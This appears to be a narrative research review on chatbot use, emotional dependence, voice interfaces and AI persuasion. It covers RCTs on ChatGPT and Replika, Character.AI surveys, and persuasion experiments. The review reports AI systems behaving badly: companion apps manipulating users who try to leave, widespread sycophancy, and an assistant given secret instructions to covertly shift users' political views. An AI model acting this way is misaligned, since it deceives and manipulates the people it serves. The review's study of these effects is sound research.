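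This narrative review interprets the studies without pooling their numbers. The logs of the original search no longer exist, but every included study was later checked against published records, and the review describes the set as non-exhaustive. Ten of the studies had passed peer review and two were preprints. This evidence falls short of showing attachment, but it is too thin to show that there is none. If researchers never asked people how they felt when the chatbot was unavailable, they could not have found distress at separation, however common it was.

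Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reached a similar view from 51 papers. Only 22 supplied direct evidence about users' experiences or what correlates with their AI use, and none supported a firm causal account. Most were one-time surveys, which can show that lonely people use chatbots more but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Yan also worked alone and kept no complete search history. The two reviews probably draw on some of the same small literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

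Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. One survey described in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, a category so broad that it does little to distinguish a disorder from ordinary use of a popular product.

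Critics can accept all this and still worry, because people can be harmed without meeting a clinical definition. Some users also describe the stricter signs. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on a study of 334 posts from 14 online boards, in which users described preoccupation, distress and failed attempts to quit. Willpower was often not enough, although people hooked on role-play did well when they took up drawing or writing fan fiction instead. People post on such boards because they have a problem, so the study can't show how common the problem is among all users.

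Asking users directly may not show how many of them treat AI as a companion. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% behaved in companionship-like ways in their chat logs, while 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. How worrying the gap is depends on what the researchers counted, since telling a chatbot about a breakup is more worrying than thanking it.

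Averages can also hide a small number of serious cases. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, which found no significant effects of the chatbot designs it compared. If each user faces the same small risk *r* of serious harm, the chance of seeing no case among *n* people is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *r* is above roughly 3/*n*. So even if none of the 981 had come to serious harm, the trial could not have ruled out, with 95% confidence, a risk of up to about 0.3%. Among the 150 million people who use ChatGPT's voice features each week, 0.3% would be about 450,000.

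The people most at risk may also be the most likely to confide in AI assistants. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for mental health support, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The worst outcome critics fear is that long conversations feed delusions in vulnerable people. According to *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, direct evidence for this is still limited and comes mainly from individual cases and conceptual papers.

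Among 150 million people, many will have a crisis in any given week whatever software they use, and individual cases don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Ben Tappin, who writes about research on persuasion, makes this the main theme of *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), arguing that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. In one experiment he describes, 15 minutes with the language model GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube did not reduce it. The experiment did not test time with a friend, which might have reduced loneliness more.

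Tappin applies the same reasoning to flattery. A study in *Science* found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the people were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. A spouse or an old friend might take the user's side even more readily than a chatbot would. That is plausible, though Tappin doesn't claim to have shown it. He also acknowledges that wide adoption of chatbots complicates his approach by changing the alternatives, since the friend a user would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

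### Few openings and a way out

Tappin thinks the widespread worry about political persuasion by chatbots is rather overblown. Most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so a campaign's main difficulty is getting their attention. In most experiments, people talk to a persuasive chatbot for five to ten minutes. Outside the laboratory, far fewer people would agree to that than would watch a 30-second advertisement.

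In a hypothetical example, an advertisement reaches a million people and changes the minds of one in every thousand, or 1,000 people. A chatbot is 20 times as persuasive, but only 10,000 people are willing to talk to it, so it changes the minds of 200. It would have to be 100 times as persuasive as the advertisement to change as many minds.

Sceptics can add that the user of a general assistant normally chooses the subject. If someone asks for a soup recipe, the assistant has no reason to discuss an election, and she would probably notice if it did, as Grok's users noticed its remarks about South Africa. Users can also switch assistants, as Teddy did when ChatGPT got stuck on a problem and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek solved it at once. Even users who stay can put the same question to a rival, and a clinic that is paying one assistant's company is unlikely to be paying the other's too.

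The argument about attention works best for a political campaign, which has to find an audience, while the maker of a popular assistant already has one. It also works better for voting than for shopping, because shoppers bring up the subject themselves. A user who asks for a dentist is already giving the attention that a clinic would otherwise have to buy, and has no reason to find it odd when the assistant recommends a particular clinic.

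Leaving an assistant helps only with faults that users can see. Teddy knew that ChatGPT was stuck, but few people ask a second assistant about a recommendation that looks fine.

Some users also find it hard to leave. An audit described by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute found that five of six companion apps used emotionally manipulative tactics when users signalled that they were leaving. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some people grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial that proposes a framework for studying such bonds, points out that an equally capable assistant may not feel like the same companion. If so, rival products offer little help to someone who wants a particular companion back.

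But most of this evidence concerns companion apps and may not apply to general assistants. In another study the Harvard institute describes, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Muse, which users can name and give an avatar, may fall between the two.

Critics can also reply that the sceptics have in mind a text chatbot that only answers questions. An assistant with a camera may see a worn-out kitchen when its user asks only about a leaking tap. If it remembers the kitchen, it can mention new cupboards a month later, when she says she has had a pay rise. OpenAI's Dots can already send the first message, so the user doesn't always choose the subject. And an agent with permission to buy things can choose the shop itself, without persuading her that it is better.

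So far, this concern is mostly inferred from what the products can do. Beacock and colleagues finished their fieldwork in July 2025, before agents were widespread, so we can learn little from their participants' habits about how people will behave with an assistant that acts for them. The companies also limit what such an assistant can do unasked. Muse, for example, checks with its user before it makes a purchase. The user can then refuse a product she doesn't want, but she would have to look at other shops herself to know whether it was a good choice.

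## The evidence on voice, confiding and dependence

Critics expect people to trust a human-sounding assistant too much and come to depend on it, while sceptics reply that few users are harmed. Researchers have tested parts of this dispute in trials lasting a few weeks and in surveys that followed people for about a year. They have found no clear evidence that voice makes people more dependent than text does. They have often found that people who use chatbots heavily, or mainly for company, are worse off than other users, but it is much less clear that the chatbots cause this.

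### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The most direct test of voice is a four-week randomized controlled trial by Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They assigned people to different versions of the product at random, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the version.

About a third of the participants typed. Another third spoke to a neutral voice, which the researchers had instructed to behave professionally, and the rest spoke to an engaging voice with livelier intonation and more emotional replies. The researchers also varied the topic. Some participants could talk about anything, some received a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received impersonal prompts, such as how historical events shaped technology.

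Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes harm. They detected no significant effect of either the medium or the topic on any of these.

A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. With about 327 people per medium, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), or about 0.17 points on the trial's loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 4. The team adjusted for people's starting scores, which makes somewhat smaller differences detectable. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day across participants and less than 28 for the heaviest user.

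Participants who chose to talk for longer did worse, whichever version they had. In the March 2025 version of the paper, each extra minute a day went with 0.03 points more loneliness, 0.05 points less contact with other people, 0.04 points more problematic use and 0.10 points more emotional dependence (if the coefficients are in points per minute, as the paper plots them). If the relationship is linear, ten extra minutes a day would go with a full point more dependence on a scale of 1 to 5, on which participants averaged 1.45 after the first week.

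The study did not randomly assign how long people talked, so this finding is a correlation. The team adjusted for each participant's loneliness at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose partner left in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier at the end, even if the conversations helped.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

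### The early result that favoured voice

The March 2025 version of the paper reported more than the later one does. It found that people who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. As daily use increased, people with the neutral voice socialized less and used the chatbot more problematically than people who typed.

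The revised abstract no longer reports these effects, and a weakness in the original comparison could explain why. Suppose Anna types to ChatGPT for five minutes a day and Ben speaks to it for the same time. People with the neutral voice spent an average of 1.2 minutes a day longer with ChatGPT than people who typed, so Ben would probably have spent less than four minutes typing. He is therefore less keen on chatting than Anna. If keen chatters tend to be lonelier for other reasons, Ben will end the month less lonely than Anna even if the voice had no effect on his loneliness.

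We can roughly undo the adjustment for time spent by adding back the effect of the extra time. People with the engaging voice spent 1.81 minutes a day longer than people who typed, and each extra minute a day was associated with 0.10 points more dependence. The difference between the groups then changes from −0.11 points to −0.11 + 1.81 × 0.10 = +0.07, which means slightly more dependence with the engaging voice than with typing.

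| Difference from text, in scale points | Neutral voice, equal time | Neutral voice, extra time added back | Engaging voice, equal time | Engaging voice, extra time added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.11 | +0.07 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The columns with the time added back approximate a simple comparison of the randomly assigned groups. In these columns, the benefit of voice disappears, and the remaining differences are at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for this trial to distinguish from zero. These values are only estimates from rounded figures, but they agree with the revised abstract.

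The finding about heavy use has a similar problem. The neutral voice may have become harmful with long use, but the people who kept talking to a rather cold voice for 20 minutes a day may already have been worse off than those who typed for as long.

The random assignment does support one finding, that voice lengthened the conversations. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, people with the neutral voice 5.56 and people with the engaging voice 6.16. Some of this could be because speaking and listening take longer than typing and reading. That would not explain the extra 36 seconds a day with the engaging voice, which suggests that a warmer manner held people's attention a little longer, though this matters only if the extra time does harm.

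In an automated analysis of the conversations, participants disclosed more about themselves in text than in voice, and the typed conversations contained more emotion. This also contradicts the simplest version of the critics' argument, that people open up more to a more human machine. ChatGPT responded with empathy in about 47% of its typed messages, 43% of its messages in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may find typing more private, especially in public places.

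### People who choose to speak

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the trial's companion paper from OpenAI and its partners, also covers ordinary use of ChatGPT, where people choose whether to type or speak. It reports that people who used either voice mode were more likely to have emotional conversations than people who only typed. In the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, there was no clear evidence of more emotional cues with voice.

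The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. If so, a company that looked only at its own usage records would wrongly conclude that the assistant's voice had made users emotional. The trial might also have missed a real effect, because people who chat for five minutes to meet a study's requirements may have little they want to confide.

The total time people spent with ChatGPT predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor in the analysis. The companion paper also reports that trial participants who started with worse emotional well-being tended to improve when they used the engaging voice. A warm voice may suit some people who are struggling, but the researchers looked for many patterns in the same data, so this one would need a new trial designed to test it.

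Four of the trial's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which sells the product they studied. That is a reason to treat the apparent lack of harm from voice with some caution, although the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is unfavorable to the company.

### Three weeks with Replika

The trial of ChatGPT cannot show whether talking to a chatbot is better or worse than doing something else. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, made such a comparison by randomly assigning 183 people either to chat by text with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle. Participants did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and sent in screenshots as proof. Of these, 155 people finished the study, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group.

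The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a measure that includes friendships and a sense of belonging) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With groups this small, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is fairly large, at least about 0.45 standard deviations.

The Replika group did differ in expressing a stronger wish for company and support, on a scale of 1 to 5, after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), though no longer after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the survey question about wanting "company right now" didn't specify whose company, so some participants may have wanted Replika's.

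Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked 130 of the participants whether they had carried on. In the Replika group 22% had, compared with 62% of the group that played word games. Six of the 65 people in the Replika group were still using the app, and 26 of the 65 in the word-game group were still playing. This is evidence against the idea that almost anyone who tries a companion app will form a habit of using it. But word games with a new puzzle every day are also quite habit-forming, and people assigned Replika at random may react differently from people who seek it out.

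The trial also provides little evidence about confiding, because the researchers asked participants not to give Replika sensitive or identifying information. Participants may therefore have avoided the conversations that critics worry about.

### Trust and the sense of a person

There is less evidence about trust than about loneliness. Some of the shorter studies that Akbulut and colleagues cite found more emotional trust in realistic voices than in synthetic ones. Fang and colleagues did not compare trust between versions of ChatGPT, but they asked participants at the end how much they trusted it. Those who trusted it more were also more emotionally dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.13) and used it more problematically (0.05). Trust may have led to dependence, but people who had come to depend on the chatbot may also have persuaded themselves that it was trustworthy.

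These findings are compatible, because a voice could make a better first impression without leaving anyone dependent a month later. Trusting an assistant's answers is also different from needing it for comfort. A user might too readily trust a pleasant voice's answer about whether she can take two medicines together, yet never miss the voice when it is switched off. A trial that measures only loneliness and emotional dependence would record no harm to her.

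The ChatGPT trial tested personality as well as voice, because the researchers changed both what the engaging voice said and how it sounded. Speech-emotion software rated the engaging voice as happier than the neutral one, and people made more small talk with it. They also told it more about their lives and thoughts, but they expressed their feelings about equally to both voices. The result for feelings gives some reason to doubt that a warmer character makes people open up emotionally, as some designers hope and some critics fear.

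In the March version, people who heard a voice that sounded like the opposite sex also ended the month 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. Because the two voices were assigned at random, this is better evidence than most of the other links between users' characteristics and their outcomes. The researchers still treated it as exploratory, and they examined so many characteristics that some striking results would probably have appeared by chance.

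Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how much they saw Replika as having feelings, intentions and awareness. Those who wanted company more at the start saw more of these qualities in it (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness did not predict this. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52).

The researchers think this may be a concern, because it suggests that people who want company may be the most affected. However, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly said it had helped, and their scores on the separate measure of social health were no different. They may simply have liked Replika, and so been more inclined to think it had a mind and to credit it with improving their lives. Some people in the other group saw humanlike qualities in the word games too.

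Users may also carry over their view of one chatbot to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 users of companion apps, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of the generic chatbot had moved significantly closer to their views of their own companions. The study had no comparison group and all participants already used companion apps, so it does not show that a newcomer would come to see a plain assistant as a companion. But it suggests that habitual companion users might still treat an assistant as a companion even if a company removed its name and charm.

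### Confiding in Character.AI

The best-known finding on confiding concerns Character.AI, an app where people chat with user-created characters, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app and analysed 464,687 chat messages that 237 of them donated. The researchers surveyed each person once and compared different kinds of user, without assigning anyone to use the app in a particular way.

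Only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason for using the app. Nearly everyone who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship, but some of these conversations were role-play.

Among people who used Character.AI equally intensively, those who used it mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was 0.22 points when the comparison adjusted for how many close friends and relatives people had, but not for how intensively they used the app. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a lack of friends, which also makes people more likely to seek companionship from the app.

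The link between confiding in the app and well-being depended on why people used it. Among those who used it mainly for purposes other than companionship, people who were one standard deviation more willing to disclose personal matters scored 0.08 points higher on well-being. Among those who used it mainly for companionship, those more willing to disclose by the same amount scored 0.30 points lower (0.08 − 0.38). The second result is surprising because confiding in another person usually goes with better well-being.

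The finding is also fragile. In a second measure of companionship, the researchers looked for words such as "friend" in people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots. By that measure, about half of the sample used the app for companionship, and the link between confiding and well-being did not differ significantly between these users and the rest. The finding therefore rests largely on the 133 or so people who chose companionship as their main purpose.

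The same caution applies to heavy use. The gap in well-being between companionship users and others was wider among people who used the app intensively, because heavier use went with higher well-being among the others but made little difference among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31, or about −0.01 points for each standard deviation). In the ChatGPT trial, by contrast, heavier users did worse. One possible reason is that the Character.AI survey's measure of intensity includes pride in using the chatbots as well as frequency of use, and people tend to be proud of a hobby they enjoy.

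Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the research, reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel "not better but worse." The research surveyed each person only once, so it cannot show that confiding made them feel worse. The most personal conversations were often about emotional distress (60.8%) and sometimes about suicidal thoughts (18.0%). People in that much distress have more to confide and lower well-being, whether or not confiding helps them.

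But the survey gives some reason to doubt that AI companions make up for a lack of friends. If they did, using them for companionship should have been associated with better outcomes among people with few close ties than among people with many. Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two groups.

### The same users a year later

Following people over time can help establish whether low well-being or heavy use comes first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reported on 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about 12 months after the first. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app.

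People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. They also tended to use it more for companionship and to disclose more to it, even after the researchers controlled for how much they did both at the start. People can therefore come to use an app for companionship after starting to use it for something else. This matters for general assistants, because someone who first asks for recipes may later talk about their divorce.

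How people used the app in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for their starting well-being and later use. The link was indirect, through people who continued using the app. At the second survey, use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation more in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two links heavier use, through less in-person contact, to well-being about 0.024 standard deviations lower. This is a very small difference for an average user, although a few people could have larger ones.

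The order of events is also less certain than the year between surveys suggests, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. A user who had moved to a new city might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more with a character, all because of the move. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them. Those who did return had started with lower well-being and had used the app less intensively. The team corrected for such differences as best it could, but these corrections cannot show how the people who left fared.

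Another 12-month study found a similar pattern outside Character.AI. It followed adults in four English-speaking countries and found that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may in turn make them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). If both effects are real, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other. But this study was also observational, so something else in people's lives might drive both their loneliness and their chatbot use.

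*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), which combined social media data with 18 interviews, found that users of companion apps wrote more about grief and about other people, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In the interviews, people described feeling validated and rehearsing social situations, while some also relied on the chatbot too much or withdrew from others. Writing about grief can be a healthy way to deal with it, so even a clear change in people's language is hard to classify as a benefit or a harm.

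Experiments on single conversations have more encouraging results. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The GPT-3 experiment that Tappin describes had a similar result. Talking to a chatbot could well comfort someone for an evening and still, over a year, leave them with less reason to call a friend. The Replika trial falls between these time scales and found neither lasting relief nor lasting harm after three weeks. The short experiments show that chatbots can help at the time, but the evidence of long-term harm is weaker because it relies on comparisons between people who chose different habits.

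### Companion apps, general assistants and newer voices

Most of the worrying evidence comes from companion apps. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed chats that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only storytelling. In 63.2% of the 114 conversations, the user showed at least one behaviour that the researchers link to emotional overreliance on a chatbot, such as repeatedly seeking support or doubting their own judgement. But such behaviour appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages, and only 12 conversations (10.5%) contained evidence of harm.

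Signs of reliance were common in the donated chats, and visible harm was much rarer. This fits the objection in the review by Impram and Szabo's team that involvement alone is not attachment or addiction. But chats show only the harm that users mention, and people may not donate their most troubling conversations. The donors had also taken part in the survey by Hwang and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence about companion users.

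A five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, comes closer to testing whether people should confide in a general assistant. The researchers randomly assigned 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi about social and emotional matters, ideally for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others kept using AI and the internet as usual. The people who confided became more attached to their chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also reported enjoying other people's company more as the weeks went by. In the ChatGPT trial, having personal rather than impersonal conversations also had no detectable effect on dependence or loneliness.

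These two trials suggest that a few weeks of confiding in a general assistant does most people little harm, but they do not show that it is safe for the people who would confide most. Researchers had to prompt the participants, who averaged five minutes a day, to raise personal matters. Such trials are unlikely to include someone who spends three hours a night, unprompted, telling an assistant about her suicidal thoughts.

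The technology has also changed since these trials, none of which tested full-duplex speech (in which the assistant can listen while it talks), live video or smart glasses. The ChatGPT trial used an older voice system that often interrupted people. An automated analysis found that about 14% of the engaging voice's messages ignored the user's boundaries, for example when the user seemed to need space, compared with about 3% of ChatGPT's typed messages. Fang and colleagues suspect that the difference was partly because the voice cut people off before they had formed their thoughts.

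GPT-Live interrupts less, which could increase or decrease dependence. People might feel better after conversations where the assistant lets them finish, but they might also grow fonder of it. OpenAI tests whether GPT-Live's replies encourage emotional reliance, but these tests cannot measure how months of use affect people.

PsyPost's *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* offers limited evidence on assistants that share a user's surroundings. It describes an experiment in which students pictured an emotionally intelligent chatbot appearing in their own physical space through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. They felt closer to it than students who pictured only text, and expected it to do more for their psychological well-being and more damage to their social lives. Despite the article's title, the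 students were only predicting these effects. People are often poor at predicting how a new product will change their habits, so the result is more a reason to run a real trial with smart glasses than evidence of what the trial would find.

These studies also provide little evidence about teenagers. Participants in the ChatGPT trial were 40 on average, and those in the Replika trial and the Character.AI surveys were all adults. Yet according to a national survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, about three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month.

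## The evidence on persuasion by spoken and everyday assistants

The evidence that chatbots can change people's minds is much stronger than the evidence that they make people dependent. In large experiments, people's views change noticeably after they discuss an issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. It is less certain that assistants change people's views when people use them for their own purposes, or that spoken assistants persuade better than text ones.

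### What a persuasive conversation can do

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants exchanged typed messages with a chatbot that argued for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition. Others watched a person make the same case in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots raised support for the policy by about 20 percentage points, and the video by about 14. The chatbots' arguments against a higher minimum wage moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with an estimated six for an advertisement.

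People also gave the chatbots much more attention, since a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison therefore measures how each method affects the people it reaches, but not how many people would stay to the end.

According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The advantage over a fixed message fits Rosenberg's argument that an assistant becomes more persuasive by responding to its user's reactions, but it may also arise because a conversation contains more arguments.

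AI can also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned more money the better they did against the AI. Most of them then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

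| Human persuaders | Change in views, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

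Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up. This is some of the most direct evidence that people trust an adviser's competence too much, although a fast-talking person might mislead them just as easily.

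Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

An assistant can also influence what people do. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study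 and 19.7 in another.

In the petition experiments, the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, an assistant could get a user to act on her views without changing them, and a survey of opinions would not detect this.

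Participants in these experiments were paid to hold the conversations. Ben Tappin, who co-wrote both the donation and petition studies, doubts that many people would choose to have such conversations, though he does not dispute that the conversations are persuasive.

### Ten minutes of speech about feminism

Research on persuasion by AI has mostly used typed conversations. In *The AI's Poker Face* (October 2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues reported what they believe is the first large study of persuasion in live speech by chatbots with a fixed opinion. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate their view of feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far), before and after the experiment.

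The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group talked to GPT-4o with no instruction about which view to take. Another talked to a version told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and a third to one told to maintain that it had gone too far. The researchers told both of these versions to hold their position if they could defend it, but did not tell them to persuade anyone. The control group talked to no AI and recorded a short spoken statement of their own views, to account for the effect of thinking aloud.

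Conversations averaged just over ten minutes and about 16 turns. People could interrupt the AI, but a separate text-to-speech model read its replies aloud. In that respect, the system resembled ChatGPT's early cascade more than GPT-Live.

All three versions changed people's opinions compared with the control group:

| What the AI was told | Average shift on the 11-point scale |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
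| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |
| Nothing about which view to take | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The "not far enough" version had more effect on people who initially disagreed with it. For each point closer to "too far" on the scale that people started, their views moved about a quarter of a point more. This counts against the idea that the AI only reinforced people's existing views.

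The result for the version without an assigned view is probably the most relevant to everyday assistants, because it suggests that a model can shift opinions without anyone intending it to. Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o leans towards the feminist side and argues that side better. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject in 55%. It engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the users who disagreed with it. But there may be fewer good arguments for that position, and some participants may have felt uncomfortable giving an anti-feminist answer after a friendly conversation about feminism. The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart because they tested only one topic.

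The researchers also examined sycophancy, which they defined as the AI validating the user's opinion or softening every challenge until it was barely a challenge. Another AI model, whose ratings they checked against human coders, classified 98% of conversations without an assigned view as sycophantic, and about 87% of the others. People who had sycophantic conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more, were in a better mood afterwards and found the AI more persuasive, but sycophancy was not associated with any change in their opinions.

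So flattery was associated with how people felt about the conversation, and may have affected it, while the arguments seem to have changed their opinions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is thin. If the three groups were about equal in size, only about 40 of the 452 conversations contained no flattery. The estimated association between flattery and opinion was −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the true figure could plausibly be as much as half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole shift produced by the AI without an assigned view. The researchers also did not assign flattery at random. And a single conversation cannot show whether flattery makes people come back, which would give the AI more chances to persuade them.

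People were poor judges of how much the AI had influenced them. They found the three versions about equally persuasive, although one had moved opinions more than twice as far as the others.

The experiment shows that a spoken assistant can change opinions, but it cannot show that speech persuades more than text, because no participants typed to the AI. Frantzi and colleagues also tested only one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

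*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how beliefs shift during a conversation, included a small spoken test. Twenty-four people talked with GPT-5 for four turns about a general claim, such as that social media make people stupid. Their views moved significantly further towards the AI's side than those of a control group (p = 0.002). They could also read a transcript on the screen, so some of the effect may have come from reading.

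Moore and colleagues' groups were very small. The total they report across all groups implies a control group of only nine people. They also did not test speech against text. A simple comparison of the 24 people in the spoken group with the 32 in the most similar typed group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

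Speech could plausibly make an assistant more or less persuasive. A pleasant voice may win trust, but the AI that beat the debaters did so by producing a lot of text very quickly, and nobody can speak that fast and be understood. At 150 words a minute, an assistant would need about two minutes to say what the typed AI displayed in under a second. In the debating experiments, the AI alone typically wrote about 1,800 words per conversation, while the spoken conversations about feminism averaged about 1,300 words from both sides together.

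### Eight weeks of covert argument

Outside an experiment, an assistant can persuade users about a subject only if there is a reason to mention it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment that tested how much this matters. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice input and a hands-free mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

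Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the assistant by completing weekly tasks such as planning trips. Those who already used AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. Average trust in the new assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week with an assistant. One group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. The instructions were to mention the subject in passing, at most once in a conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the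 end. The researchers chose this topic because few Americans hold firm views on it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI.

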